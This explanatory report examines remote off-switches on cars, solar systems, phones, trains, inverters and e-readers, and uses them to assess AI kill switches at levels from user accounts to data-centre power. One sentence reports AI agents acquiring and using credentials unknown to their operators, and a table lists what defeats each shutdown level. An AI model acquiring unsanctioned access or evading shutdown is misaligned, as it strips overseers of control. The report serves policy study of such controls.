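# What remote disable technologies reveal about the abuse risks of AI off-switches

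## What is a remote off-switch and how does it work?

An off-switch is any mechanism that lets someone stop, lock or restrict a system. A remote off-switch works over a network, so the person using it doesn't need physical access to the system. A remote disable is the use of such a switch. Lenders, manufacturers, governments and criminals have used remote off-switches on cars, phones, tractors, trains and computers. AI models joined the list in June 2026, when a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to take two of its newest models offline worldwide.

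Emergency shutdown is much older than computer networks. Refineries and chemical plants have systems that halt a process when instruments detect a hazard. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starts from that industrial meaning. In a factory, the worker who hits the red button usually stands near the machine and is among the people it might hurt. When a switch works over a network, the switch holder, meaning the person or body technically able to operate it, may be in another country, may not own the system, and may want something quite different from what its user wants.

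### The parts of an off-switch

Whatever the system, a remote off-switch has the same six parts:

1. A switch holder.
2. A rule for when to act. It may sit in a contract, a statute or a piece of software, or only in somebody's head.
3. A channel that carries the message, such as a mobile network.
4. A check that the message is genuine.
5. A part that stops the system, such as a relay in a car or a server that refuses requests.
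6. A way to restore the system afterwards.

A car bought on credit illustrates all six. Some lenders require a starter interrupt device, which lets them prevent the engine from starting. PassTime (2010), which makes such devices, tells installers to cut the wire that runs from the ignition switch to the starter solenoid (the electromagnetic switch that sends current to the starter motor) and splice the device into the gap. While the device keeps the circuit closed, the key works as usual. When the device opens the circuit, turning the key does not crank the engine.

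The lender sets the rule for when the car is disabled. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2023), the US consumer finance regulator alleged in its complaint that a Georgia car-loan company's procedure was to sound warning tones for the first four days after a missed payment and disable the car on the fifth, unless the borrower had promised to pay. This is a small example of a graded response, a series of steps that begins with something milder than a full stop.

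On day five, an employee opens the borrower's record and clicks "Disable Starter". The screen reports success and logs the date, the time and the employee's name. Dealers evidently misread that message, because *Disable Starter Through PassTime Is Not Instant*, an AutoManager help page for dealership software, explains that it means only that PassTime has accepted and queued the command. Nothing changes in the car until its device next checks in. A garage or a dead spot can delay that for a long time, and the customer can drive off normally until then.

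A US patent for a similar device, *Starter-interrupt device incorporating global positioning system functionality*, describes how the command then reaches the car. Software at an operations centre puts the command in a data packet and sends it through a mobile carrier to a modem in the car. The device compares the sender's server address and port with a list of authorised servers in its memory. The design also allows for passwords and encryption. If the sender is on the list, a small processor opens the starter circuit, and an acknowledgement goes back to the operations centre.

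That check verifies which server sent the command, but not whether the borrower missed a payment or which employee clicked the button. If the lender makes a bookkeeping error, the car will still accept the resulting command as genuine. Firms control employee access within their own systems. GPS Insight, a vehicle-tracking company, gives the function by default only to the administrator, who can extend it to colleagues, according to its *Starter Disable FAQ*. A stricter firm could add multi-party approval, which requires a set number of people to agree before the switch works.

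The device is wired to interrupt the starter and leave a running engine alone, so a command that arrives mid-journey has no effect until the driver parks and switches off. The parked car is in a safe state, the condition in which a stopped system does least harm. A safe state is harder to find for a system that is busy with something critical. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed, gives this as one reason why shutting down an AI system can be difficult. A task such as driving has to pass to some other system first.

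An "Enable Starter" command sent along the same route lets the car start again. The borrower also has one control, an emergency override. According to Easy Auto's *PassTime Frequently Asked Questions*, which the car dealer wrote for its customers, the borrower activates it by turning the key on and off five times within 30 seconds, or by using an app, a keypad or a 24-hour telephone line.

### Stop commands and expiring permissions

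The message in that example is a stop command. If it never arrives, the car keeps running. Many early devices instead used an expiring permission, which the user had to renew to keep the system running.

Simon, Simon and Mueller patented one version in *Loan repay enforcement system* (2001). The device computes the next payment deadline and a matching reference code. A borrower who pays receives the code and types it into a keypad in the car. If the correct code is not entered by the deadline, the device interrupts the ignition. The inventors modeled this on the telephone company. They argued that people pay phone bills reliably because their service is cut off if they don't, whereas repossessing a car is slow and expensive. By 2004, one manufacturer reported sales of about 160,000 keypad units to some 1,600 dealers, according to F&I and Showroom's *Dealers and Lenders Use Starter-Interrupt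 Devices to Reduce Risk* (2004). Those units began a countdown three days before each due date.

As long as everything works, a borrower would notice little difference between the two designs. They part ways when something breaks.

Suppose the mobile network fails. A car that waits for stop commands stays in its previous state, so a car that was running keeps running and the lender bears the loss. But a car that was already locked stays locked, since the release cannot get through either. GPS Insight's *Using Starter Disable* warns customers that they carry the risk of being unable to move a vehicle in an emergency. With an expiring permission that travels by network, a long enough outage stops every car, including those whose owners have paid. (The keypad avoids this, at the price of some typing, because a borrower can collect the code by any route.)

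If the lender disappears, cars controlled by stop commands keep working indefinitely, except for those already locked, which stay locked. With expiring permissions, the whole fleet stops within one payment period unless someone else takes over issuing the codes.

Which design is safer depends on what the system does. Stopping by default protects people when the danger comes from the system running, as with a chemical process out of control, but it hurts people who depend on the system and may have done nothing wrong. Designers can also mix the two. The patent for the GPS device includes a "fail-safe" under which a car disables itself if it leaves its permitted area and cannot reach the operations centre. This protects the lender, but it could strand a driver who has no signal outside that area.

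However the message works, the switch can lock a system, degrade it, erase its data or withdraw a service it depends on. Locking leaves the system intact but unusable until someone releases it, as with the starter. Degrading lets the system keep running with reduced function. The same GPS patent, for example, allows for limiting a car's speed after a missed payment. Erasing destroys data, which only a backup can restore. Companies can erase staff phones and laptops through a device management system, which is software that configures, locks or erases an organisation's machines remotely. Withdrawing a service leaves the user's own equipment untouched but cuts off something it needs, as when a telephone company disconnects a line. Being able to restore a system matters as much as being able to stop it, because a mistaken lock may lose somebody a day's work, but a mistaken erasure can be permanent.

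### The AI equivalents, level by level

Large AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore divide the problem into intervention levels, from the hardware and power supply up to the software and connections through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", or switch holders, who have technical control of the switch there and need not be the developer or owner of the AI. Each level also offers narrow and broad actions. A network operator can block one internet address or sever the links between many, and someone who controls the hardware can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. These actions differ in reach, meaning how many systems or people one use of the switch affects. Broader action causes more collateral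 damage.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, arranges similar measures as a ladder and explains why each might fail. Together, the two accounts give roughly this picture, with a few gaps filled by inference from how the services work.

| Level | Switch holder | Reach, narrowest to widest | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
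| User account | The model's supplier | One user to a whole customer organisation | The user opens another account |
| Agent credentials | The organisation running the agent, or the service that issued them | One request to a whole company account | Credentials that no human knows about |
| Hosted model | The developer | One model for some users to all users worldwide | Copies running on other people's hardware |
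| Cloud provider | The cloud company or data centre operator | One customer's servers to a whole facility | An operator who is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Network | Transit providers, internet exchanges, data centre landlords | One address to every connection of a site | A single missed path |
| Chip | The data centre operator, or a licence issuer under some proposals | One chip to every chip that needs the licence | Tampering with the hardware |
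| Data centre power | The site operator; from outside, the utility, grid operator or government | One site to everything on the same supply | Backup power, or computers abroad |

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running code or sending email. It relies on credentials such as passwords, access tokens and accounts. If these are blocked, the agent can still compute but can no longer get much done. Axios describes a commercial product of this kind, MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch", which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. The vendor says the shutdown order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that depends on having a complete list of the agent's credentials. Colgan and colleagues report that agents have already acquired and used credentials and accounts unknown to their operators.

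Off-switches built into hardware are less selective. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill-switches and limits on the connections between chips among the controls a data centre could have. In Hall's September 2026 Scientific American article, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggests an expiring permission. Each chip would need a message from the authorities every minute, and without it the system would not run. Proposed chip licences rest on the same idea. As the car example shows, an outage lasting a few minutes could halt hospitals' and banks' AI services along with any dangerous one.

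Colgan and colleagues put cutting the electricity last in their sequence of measures because it is the most costly and least precise. It may also have no immediate effect. In two recent events, backup generation kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

Which level to use depends on the incident. To stop a customer who is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues would consider blocking an address or restricting access to the service. Stopping an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require using several broader switches at once and coordinating people who have never worked together. They write that before anyone gives an order, someone has to establish where the incident originates, what the least disruptive remedy is, who controls it and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that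 a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" but that a global one would be almost impossible.

### Hosted models and released weights

To make a car that can be stopped remotely, someone has to cut a wire and install a modem. A hosted model, which runs on servers owned by its supplier or a cloud company, needs no such device. The user's computer sends a question to the servers over the internet, and they send back an answer. The supplier can end access at any time by refusing requests, even if nobody has built an off-switch. In effect, the user has a permission that expires after each request. Access also ends if the supplier goes bankrupt or its servers fail, even though nobody decided to end it.

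The June 2026 order worked through this built-in control. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, reports that the US Commerce Department used export control law on June 12 to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so it cut off everyone. The reach of an off-switch therefore depends on which users its holder can tell apart, however the order is worded.

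By contrast, a developer cannot remotely switch off copies of a model once it has published the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it without the developer. The developer has no channel to a downloaded copy, and the copy doesn't check for messages and has no part that would carry out a shutdown command. The developer can take down the download page and ask people to delete their copies, but it cannot withdraw the model from use. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so, as Colgan and colleagues point out, the sites that could host a copy are more numerous, smaller and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it. A copy can still be stopped through its hardware, network or power supply, but somebody must locate these first.

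A developer can also lose control of a model without publishing its weights. Colgan and colleagues imagine a developer that licenses its weights privately to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model and runs it in rented data centre space. The developer then has a contract with the firm but no way to switch the model off remotely.

### Who, against whom, and with what remedy

In June 2008, the security writer Bruce Schneier responded to a planned feature that would let police shut off car engines remotely, and to a Microsoft patent application for devices that would obey broadcast orders, such as a ban on photography in a locker room. In *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch*, Schneier (2008) asked who would have authority over other people's devices, how they would get it, and "What prevents them from abusing that power?" He also asked whether owners could override a restriction,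 and whether somebody else could override the override. He suggested that a burglar might use the photography ban to stop a security camera from recording, and that police might use it to stop people filming them. He thought such authority would be comparatively easy to arrange in closed, specialised systems and much harder across devices of many kinds from many makers.

Eighteen years later, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) finds it still unclear who would use an off-switch on an AI system, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified. Another question to add to Schneier's is what happens after a mistake. The CFPB's *USASF Servicing LLC* records a judgment for consumers against the Georgia car-loan company in November 2024, after the company had filed for bankruptcy. For any off-switch, on a car or on an AI model, the evidence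 has to show who can use it, against whom, and what remedy is available to anyone it wrongly stops.

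## How have lenders used remote locks on borrowers?

When a borrower stops paying for a car, the lender traditionally finds it, tows it away and sells it. Repossessing cheaper goods often isn't worth the trip. Fenix International sold small solar power systems on credit in Uganda, mostly to people in hard-to-reach rural areas. Even if a collector found the customer, the system might be broken, and Fenix had little use for the older parts. *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021), an economics working paper based on an experiment with Fenix's customers, reports that fewer than 5% of defaults ended in physical repossession.

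Collateral normally gives the lender something to sell and the borrower something to lose. A remote lock only gives the borrower something to lose, since the lender earns nothing from a solar system that sits disabled in somebody's house. But switching the system off and back on costs almost nothing, so the lender can disable it over a single missed payment, when sending a tow truck to repossess a car would make no sense.

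Gertler and colleagues describe this with a simple model. A borrower values the use of a device at *v* and owes a payment *p*. A lock takes away a fraction λ of that value. A borrower who has the money will pay if λ*v* is at least *p*. Suppose the device is worth $10 to her and the payment is $6. She would pay to avoid a complete lock, which would take away all $10 of value, but not to avoid a lock that would take away only half.

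In the model, a more effective lock always reduces deliberate default, but beyond some point it can leave lenders and borrowers collectively worse off. A borrower who has lost her income can't pay however strong the lock is, so a stronger lock takes more from her without benefiting the lender.

### Starter interrupt devices in US car lending

US lenders had put starter interrupt devices in more than two million vehicles, according to a 2014 press report that Gertler and colleagues cite. The typical customer is a subprime borrower, someone with a poor credit record. Many buy from "buy-here, pay-here" dealers, who sell old, high-mileage cars and usually collect the payments themselves. A buyer can in principle refuse the device and go elsewhere, but in the law review note *Preventing a Boom from Turning Bust*, Atta-Krah (2016) doubts that this is much of a choice, because subprime buyers have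 few other offers and dealers can press them to decide quickly.

Atta-Krah collected press accounts of lenders stranding drivers in unsafe neighbourhoods and keeping parents from taking children to school or hospital. In one account, a lender shut off a woman's car while she was driving her asthmatic ten-year-old daughter to an emergency room. Another woman, in Nevada, said that hers shut down on the freeway. Lenders and manufacturers reply that the devices cannot stop a moving car, which is true if they are wired correctly, so these two stories remain allegations. Nobody disputes that a device can stop a car from restarting outside the hospital. Emergency codes are supposed to let borrowers start their cars for 24 hours, but some borrowers reported that their codes didn't work or that they got only one a month.

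Some devices also contain a GPS receiver, which lets the lender find a car for repossession and track borrowers who have never missed a payment.

Atta-Krah objects mainly to the loans that starter interrupt devices encourage. The device doesn't show whether a customer can afford the payments, but if it makes a lender confident of getting the car back, the lender may approve people it would otherwise have turned down, and more borrowers will default. The evidence for this is thin. Atta-Krah notes that over 8.4% of subprime car loans made in early 2014 were delinquent by that November, but doesn't compare loans made with the device to similar loans made without it.

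The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, filed a complaint about starter interrupt devices in 2017. The CFPB later alleged that by then USASF Servicing had begun disabling the wrong cars.

### The case against USASF

According to the CFPB, USASF collected loans for an affiliated chain of 31 buy-here, pay-here dealerships. From at least March 2016, almost every car whose loan it handled had a starter interrupt device. Warnings lasted four days, during which the car beeped for ten seconds each time the driver turned it on or off.

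In its complaint, the CFPB alleged that USASF broke its own rules by wrongly disabling cars at least 7,500 times and sending more than 71,000 wrongful warnings. In at least 5,200 of the disablements, the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay. In another 1,500, USASF had explicitly promised the borrower not to disable the car. The company admitted the totals and attributed the wrongful disablements to programming errors, "system miscommunication" and human error.

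The complaint doesn't trace individual faults, so this example is hypothetical. A borrower phones and arranges to pay on Friday. The employee agrees but forgets to update the account, or updates it but the change never reaches the system that controls the device. On the fifth day the account still looks overdue, so the system sends the command to lock the device.

A borrower's account could also be wrong. USASF double-billed borrowers at least 34,000 times for insurance that cost around $100 a month. After changing its software, USASF took more than 120 days on average to correct the error. Some borrowers fell behind because of the extra charge and then had their cars repossessed.

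USASF's record also allows a rough comparison between locking and towing. The company admitted to 78 wrongful repossessions, and the CFPB alleged at least four more, compared with 7,500 wrongful disablements. Better controls don't explain the gap, because until December 2021 USASF had no process for automatically telling its repossession contractor that a borrower had paid. Timing explains some of it, since repossession usually began only at 60 days overdue, and fewer accounts get that far. But a wrongful repossession also requires a truck and a worker's time, which limits how many a company can commit, while a wrongful disablement costs the lender almost nothing. Remote locks also make it easy to disable cars maliciously. In 2010, a former employee of a Texas dealership disabled more than 100 customers' cars.

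The CFPB sued on August 2, 2023. USASF filed for bankruptcy on August 25 and never answered the complaint. A defendant who defaults admits the well-pleaded facts, according to the August 2024 opinion in the case, so the court found USASF liable without a trial. Nobody cross-examined a witness about the figures, although the company's own admissions make the main ones fairly secure.

The court accepted an expert's estimates of the harm to borrowers, which were $500 for a wrongful disablement, $100 for each day of wrongful warnings and $5,000 for a wrongful repossession. By those estimates, the disablements caused about $3.8 million in harm and the warnings about $21.3 million. At $100 a day, that is more than 212,000 days of unwarranted beeping. In the November 2024 judgment, the CFPB won $32.6 million for consumers, including refunds on an unrelated insurance product, plus a $10 million penalty.

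USASF had closed, and the judge in the CFPB case remarked that the exact wording of the ban on future violations was largely academic. The court ranked the penalty behind the claims of the company's unsecured creditors. How much of the rest of the judgment USASF could pay depended on what was left after its bankruptcy.

### What US law requires

No federal statute deals specifically with starter interrupt devices, so the CFPB relied on the general ban on unfair practices in the Consumer Financial Protection Act. A practice is unfair under that law if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. Disabling the car of someone who has paid meets this test easily. The test offers much less protection to a borrower who is five days late and signed a contract that allows the lock.

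State laws on remote locks vary. Atta-Krah found in 2016 that most states had no rules aimed at the devices. Some had given informal advice, some had passed statutes approving their use, and others had considered bills that failed. California has one of the more detailed laws. Its Civil Code requires buy-here, pay-here dealers to disclose the device in writing and to give a final warning at least 48 hours before disabling the car. In an emergency, the dealer must let the buyer start a disabled car for at least 24 hours.

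Enforcement has become less certain since the USASF judgment. In 2025 new leadership at the CFPB halted much of its enforcement work and dropped many pending cases. State attorneys general can still sue under the federal ban on unfair practices and under their own consumer laws. But someone has to notice the errors before anyone can sue over them. USASF's wrongful disablements went back to 2016, and the CFPB didn't sue until 2023.

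### What the Uganda experiment found

The best evidence that a lock can help borrowers as well as lenders comes from the experiment by Gertler and colleagues. In May 2019 they texted 27,081 Fenix customers who had finished paying for their solar systems, and 3,300 replied that they were interested in a loan for school fees. The loan was 300,000 Ugandan shillings ($81), roughly 6% of an average household's yearly income. Borrowers paid a deposit of 50,000 shillings and then owed 3,000 a day for 100 days. On a secured loan, the solar system's permission to run expired if a payment didn't arrive, and the battery stopped supplying electricity until the next payment.

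People might repay locked loans more often for two reasons. The lock may give them a stronger incentive to pay, or it may deter those who expect to miss payments, leaving the lender with borrowers who are more likely to repay. To separate these effects, the researchers randomly divided interested customers into a control group and three groups that received loan offers. In one of these three groups, customers who accepted a loan with a lock then learned that the lock would not apply.

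| Group | Lock in the offer? | Lock in force? | Took the loan | Principal repaid by day 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secured | Yes | Yes | 44% | 70% |
| Surprise unsecured | Yes | No | 46% | About 61% |
| Unsecured | No | No | 51% | 57% |

Both the secured and surprised borrowers had been willing to risk a lock, but the surprised group never faced one. The nine-point difference between these groups therefore measures the incentive. Neither the surprised group nor the unsecured group faced a lock, so the four-point difference between them measures selection. The selection effect was too small to distinguish statistically from zero. It may well be larger among new customers, because everyone in this sample had already paid off one Fenix loan.

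After 200 days, 66% of borrowers with the lock had repaid in full, compared with 47% of those without it. In the working paper, the lock raised the lender's annualised rate of return by 38 percentage points. *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2024), the journal version, reports an increase of 49 points.

Even so, Fenix lost money on the locked loans, according to the working paper. They returned an average of −3.7% a month, against −6.9% for the unlocked ones. For the experiment, Fenix had relaxed its usual eligibility rules and offered larger loans than normal. Its earlier school-fee loans, made under the usual rules, had earned 5.1% a month. This lends some support to Atta-Krah's worry about car lending, because the lock improved repayment but not by enough to make up for looser screening.

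The loans got more children into school. In a household with three school-age children, the offer of a loan raised each child's chance of being enrolled from 88% to 91%, and school spending per child rose by 26%. These gains did not differ significantly between locked and unlocked loans, so they came from the credit rather than the lock. The case for the lock is that a commercial lender would have had no reason to offer the loans without it. Fenix took part only after the researchers agreed to cover its extra losses on the unlocked loans.

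The median household with a secured loan had its lights locked off for 50 of the first 200 days. Some of those days were probably by choice, since a household could skip paying when it didn't need the light. The median borrower paid 92% annual interest. The researchers found no significant damage to families' finances or ability to cope with shocks.

I would be a mistake to carry these results straight over to cars, where a lock can cost someone a job.

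The experiment also did not count wrongful locks, although 169 of the 1,031 loans began under the wrong contract and stayed under it for 17 days on average.

### Phones on credit

Phones already have the network connection and software needed for a remote lock, whereas an installer has to add them to a car. Gertler and colleagues describe PayJoy, a San Francisco firm that has financed lockable phones since 2016 and has a large business in Mexico. Customers who have paid off their phone can pledge it again for a cash loan. Phone locking has also been widespread in India, where two of the largest consumer lenders have used it. A phone is strong collateral because people need it for so many things, often including earning the money to repay the loan.

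India's central bank has moved from stopping remote phone locking to regulating it. The September 2025 news story *RBI plans to give lenders key power to recover small loans* reported that the bank had asked lenders in 2024 to stop locking defaulters' phones, and that it planned to allow the practice again. In October 2025 a deputy governor said the question was still "under examination", according to Business Standard's *RBI examining digital phone locking as loan recovery tool, says governor*. A draft in May 2026 would have allowed restrictions only once a loan was 90 days overdue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes To Lock Loan Financed Phones In case Of Default* (2026), but the final version lets lenders start much sooner.

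The directions that the Reserve Bank of India (2026) issued to commercial banks in August take effect on January 1, 2027. They set out a graded response:

- Until a loan is 30 days overdue, the bank may not restrict the phone at all.
- From 30 days, it may add restrictions gradually, after giving notice, but outgoing calls must keep working.
- From 60 days, it may apply everything that the loan agreement allows. Incoming calls, text messages and the emergency SOS function must still work.

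In India, a bank may lock only a device that it financed, and it may not use the personal data on the device. Restrictions must not keep borrowers from doing their work. This rule will be hard to apply, since a delivery rider may need maps and mobile data all day without the bank knowing. The Reserve Bank of India's *RBI Issues Amendment Directions on ‘Conduct of Regulated Entities’* (2026) lists separate directions for other lenders, including non-bank finance companies.

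After the borrower pays, the bank has one hour to lift the restrictions. If it is late through its own fault, or restricts a phone wrongly, it owes ₹250 (roughly $3) an hour, up to the amount of the loan. Because the rate is fixed, borrowers don't have to prove what the lost hours were worth, which took an expert and a federal court in the USASF case. But the cap is low. On a ₹12,000 loan, the bank reaches it after 48 hours and owes no further compensation, however long the wrongful lock lasts.

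The borrower still has to get the mistake acknowledged. Complaints go first through the bank's own process, and the bank also holds the payment records and controls the lock. USASF's customers similarly spent time contacting the company or its device vendor about warnings they should never have received. A business that wrongly lost access to a hosted AI model would also depend on its supplier's records.

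### Prepayment by remote control

Energy suppliers in Great Britain can remotely switch a smart meter from credit to prepayment mode. The household must then pay in advance, and the supply stops when its credit runs out. To install a traditional prepayment meter against a customer's wishes, a supplier generally needed a magistrate's warrant to enter the property. A remote switch is cheaper, and it needs no warrant because nobody enters the home. The supplier can therefore make the switch without approval from anyone outside the company.

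In February 2023 the energy regulator, Ofgem, told suppliers to suspend forced installations of prepayment meters after The Times reported that agents working for British Gas had broken into vulnerable customers' homes to fit them. The rules that followed, binding since that November, also cover switching a meter to prepayment remotely. Before moving a customer to prepayment involuntarily, a supplier must make at least ten attempts to contact them and carry out a welfare visit. It may not force the switch on households at the highest risk, such as those that depend on powered medical equipment. The supplier therefore has to look for reasons against the switch beforehand, while the household still has power.

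## What have manufacturers done with control they kept after the sale?

A manufacturer's control can last as long as the product does, whereas a lender has no more reason to lock a car after the borrower's last payment. The manufacturer writes the software, sends the updates and often runs the servers the product depends on. A buyer who has paid in full may not know what the manufacturer can still do. Some manufacturers have apparently used this control to win business from rivals. Others have used it to withdraw products from use, or to act on their own judgment in a war.

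### Trains that would not start after a rival's service

In 2021 Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator in south-west Poland, invited bids to service eleven Impuls trains, which need major maintenance after a million kilometres. Newag, the manufacturer, lost to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS). SPS bid around $5.5 million, about $750,000 less than Newag, according to *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), BadCyber's report on a conference talk by the researchers who later examined the trains.

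SPS finished work on the first train and reassembled it in spring 2022. The on-board computer showed that the train was ready to run, but the inverters sent no voltage to the motors. The second train failed in the same way. When SPS coupled a working train to a stuck one to tow it, the working train stopped too. With six of its longest trains out of service, the operator had to cut its timetable and crowd passengers into shorter trains. SPS faced a contractual penalty of more than 2 million zlotys (about €0.5 million), according to Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case*. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the roughly 20,000-page maintenance manual mentioned no such system.

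Someone at SPS typed "Polish hackers" into Google and found Dragon Sector, a team that had done well in security competitions. Three researchers took the job. Their tools could load software onto the train's computer but could not copy what was already there, so they found a debugging interface and read out the memory byte by byte. They then looked for stored values that differed between trains that ran and trains that didn't. After about two months they got a train moving, 48 minutes before a delegation was due from the operator, which had been planning to end SPS's contract.

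It took months more to work out why the trains had stopped. The software varied from train to train, and so did the conditions that triggered a lock:

- **Location.** The code contained seven rectangles of GPS coordinates around Polish workshops. A train that spent at least ten days inside one would not run again. One rectangle, beside the works of the rival manufacturer PESA in Bydgoszcz, measures roughly 40 metres by 550. Another covered Newag's own workshop, but it applied only when an extra setting was on, presumably for testing.
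- **Idle time.** Some trains locked after standing still for 21 days, as rysiek (2024), in *Newag admits*, reports.
- **Replacement parts.** The computer checked the serial number of a component and blocked the train if somebody had replaced it.
- **Distance.** One train had an instruction to "break down" after a million kilometres, just when the major service was due.
- **Date.** One train, 31WE-015, reported a broken compressor late in the year.

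The date condition seems to contain a programming mistake. The train was due for service in November 2021, and its computer reported a compressor failure if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The programmer probably meant "from November 21, 2021 onwards". But the computer tests the three numbers separately, so the reported failure clears on December 1, returns on December 21 and clears again on January 1. Nobody saw the fault in 2021 because the train went into the workshop early and stayed until January. It was first seen on November 21, 2022, when mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor but the pantographs, the arms that collect current from the overhead wire, still would not go up.

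Unlike the lender's locks, these didn't need a message. The rule was stored in the train's own computer, so there was no command to intercept or log. One train did carry a device with a mobile modem, and the computer sent it information about the lock. That suggests somebody could have checked the lock remotely, but BadCyber doesn't report that anyone locked a train through the device.

The software also disguised the locks as breakdowns. Pressing a secret sequence of buttons in the cab and on the computer screen could release a lock, but after the media reported that SPS had got a train running, an update to the trains removed this sequence. Dragon Sector found undocumented functions in 24 of the 29 trains it examined. Train operators told a parliamentary group that they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, a job that took Newag ten minutes, according to the researchers'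 own follow-up talk, *We've not been trained for this* (Kowalczyk, q3k and Stepniewicz, 2024).

### Newag's denial and the lawsuits

Newag denies ever installing anything meant to make trains fail or to stop competitors from servicing them. In its December 2023 white paper, *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?"), the company argues that maintenance is only about 5% of its business and that breakdowns damage the reputation that sells new trains. It blames SPS for taking on work that requires a software licence without having or requesting one, and for then paying hackers to interfere with a safety system. It wanted operators to withdraw the repaired trains until a licensed company had checked them. 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked* found that Newag could not substantiate its claim that the repaired trains might be unsafe.

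The point about reputation has some force, but a lock limited to competitors' workshops would harm Newag's reputation much less than an ordinary fault would, because a train that fails there makes the competitor look incompetent. Even if SPS broke the rules by not having a licence, that doesn't explain why the software held the coordinates of rival workshops.

Newag has also suggested that competitors tampered with the software, but the dates make this hard to believe. According to Newag's own chronology, both the operator and SPS asked it for help to start trains in April 2022. SPS turned to Dragon Sector only after its own technicians had failed. As rysiek points out, Newag later stated in a lawsuit that the researchers had installed no modified software. Poland's computer emergency response team considered the researchers' conclusions trustworthy. The evidence that the trains contained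 locks is therefore strong, but the claim that Newag put them there deliberately remains an allegation, which it denies.

Newag had a legal reason for its admission. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (translate it back into readable code) to correct errors, including by disabling a function that stops the program from working properly. The researchers had changed values in the memory that holds a train's settings but left the program alone, because a new version would have needed certification before the trains could carry passengers. They left 31WE-015 unfixed for the same reason, as its date condition was part of the program. Newag argues that changing a setting does not correct an error, so decompiling was unnecessary. Yet the researchers could hardly have known which setting to change without reading the program. Newag also argues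 that neither the operator nor SPS ever lawfully held the software, which depends more on what the purchase contracts said.

Newag sued SPS and the researchers in the District Court of Warsaw for copyright infringement, demanding almost 6 million zlotys (about €1.4 million). SPS prepared a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the idle trains, according to Krechetov and Savenkova (2024), in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. At the first hearing, in August 2024, the judge refused Newag's request to close the trial to the public. By that December, Kowalczyk and colleagues had counted six official investigations, two of them criminal. It is unclear whether any of these proceedings had produced a ruling by late 2026.

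In its one concession, Newag said it would give operators a free licence for the control software, which they could pass on to their workshops, according to Rollingstock World's *Newag to make control system licence for Impuls trains open source*. This would remove the licensing obstacle for the next workshop, but the workshop could not tell from the licence alone whether the software contains a lock.

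### Solar inverters in the wrong country

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that a house uses. In November 2024, some owners of inverters made by the Chinese company Deye, in the United States and elsewhere, found that their units had stopped working and displayed a message saying they were not permitted in that country. Sol-Ark had the exclusive right to sell Deye's inverters in the US, and the disabled units had come through other sellers. Sol-Ark denied any part in disabling them. Deye said that an automatic authorisation check was responsible and that nobody had sent a command.

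Such a check is defensible, because equipment built for another market may not have passed American safety tests, but if safety was the reason, the manufacturer should have refused the units at installation. Instead, the check blocked units that were already powering homes, so householders suffered for a dispute between a manufacturer and its distributors. Reuters described the incident in May 2025 but could not establish how many inverters had stopped.

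### Deleted books and a dead hub

In July 2009 Amazon discovered that a company selling George Orwell's "1984" and "Animal Farm" in its Kindle store had no US rights to them. Amazon refunded the buyers and deleted the books from their e-readers. It had good reason to stop the sales, but it could have settled with the copyright owner over the copies already sold. A bookshop that has sold pirated copies has to do this, because it can't go into customers' homes to take them back. Justin Gawronski, a high school student in Michigan, had been taking notes on "1984" for a class. The notes survived, but they were of little use without the passages they referred to.

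Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologised within a week. In September the company offered to restore the books, with their notes, or pay $30. Gawronski had sued, and the settlement that autumn let Amazon keep its off-switch but legally limited when it could use it. Amazon could delete books remotely from Kindles in the US only in a few situations, including when the customer consented, a payment failed or was refunded, a court or regulator ordered it, or harmful code had to be removed.

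Revolv sold a $299 hub that let people control their lights, locks and other household devices from one app, and advertised a lifetime subscription to the online service the hub needed. Nest, the smart-home company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought Revolv in 2014 and stopped selling the hub. In May 2016 Nest turned off the servers, and the hubs stopped working.

Nest said that few people owned a hub and that it wanted to put its engineers on other products. A company can't reasonably be expected to run servers forever for a handful of customers, but Nest could have released software that let the hub work without them. The US Federal Trade Commission investigated whether the shutdown was an unfair practice, under much the same test that the CFPB later applied to USASF's car locks. It closed the investigation in July 2016 without taking action, partly because Nest had sold so few hubs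 and was offering full refunds. The decision set no rule for other companies that want to turn off their servers.

### Stopping thieves, soldiers and spies

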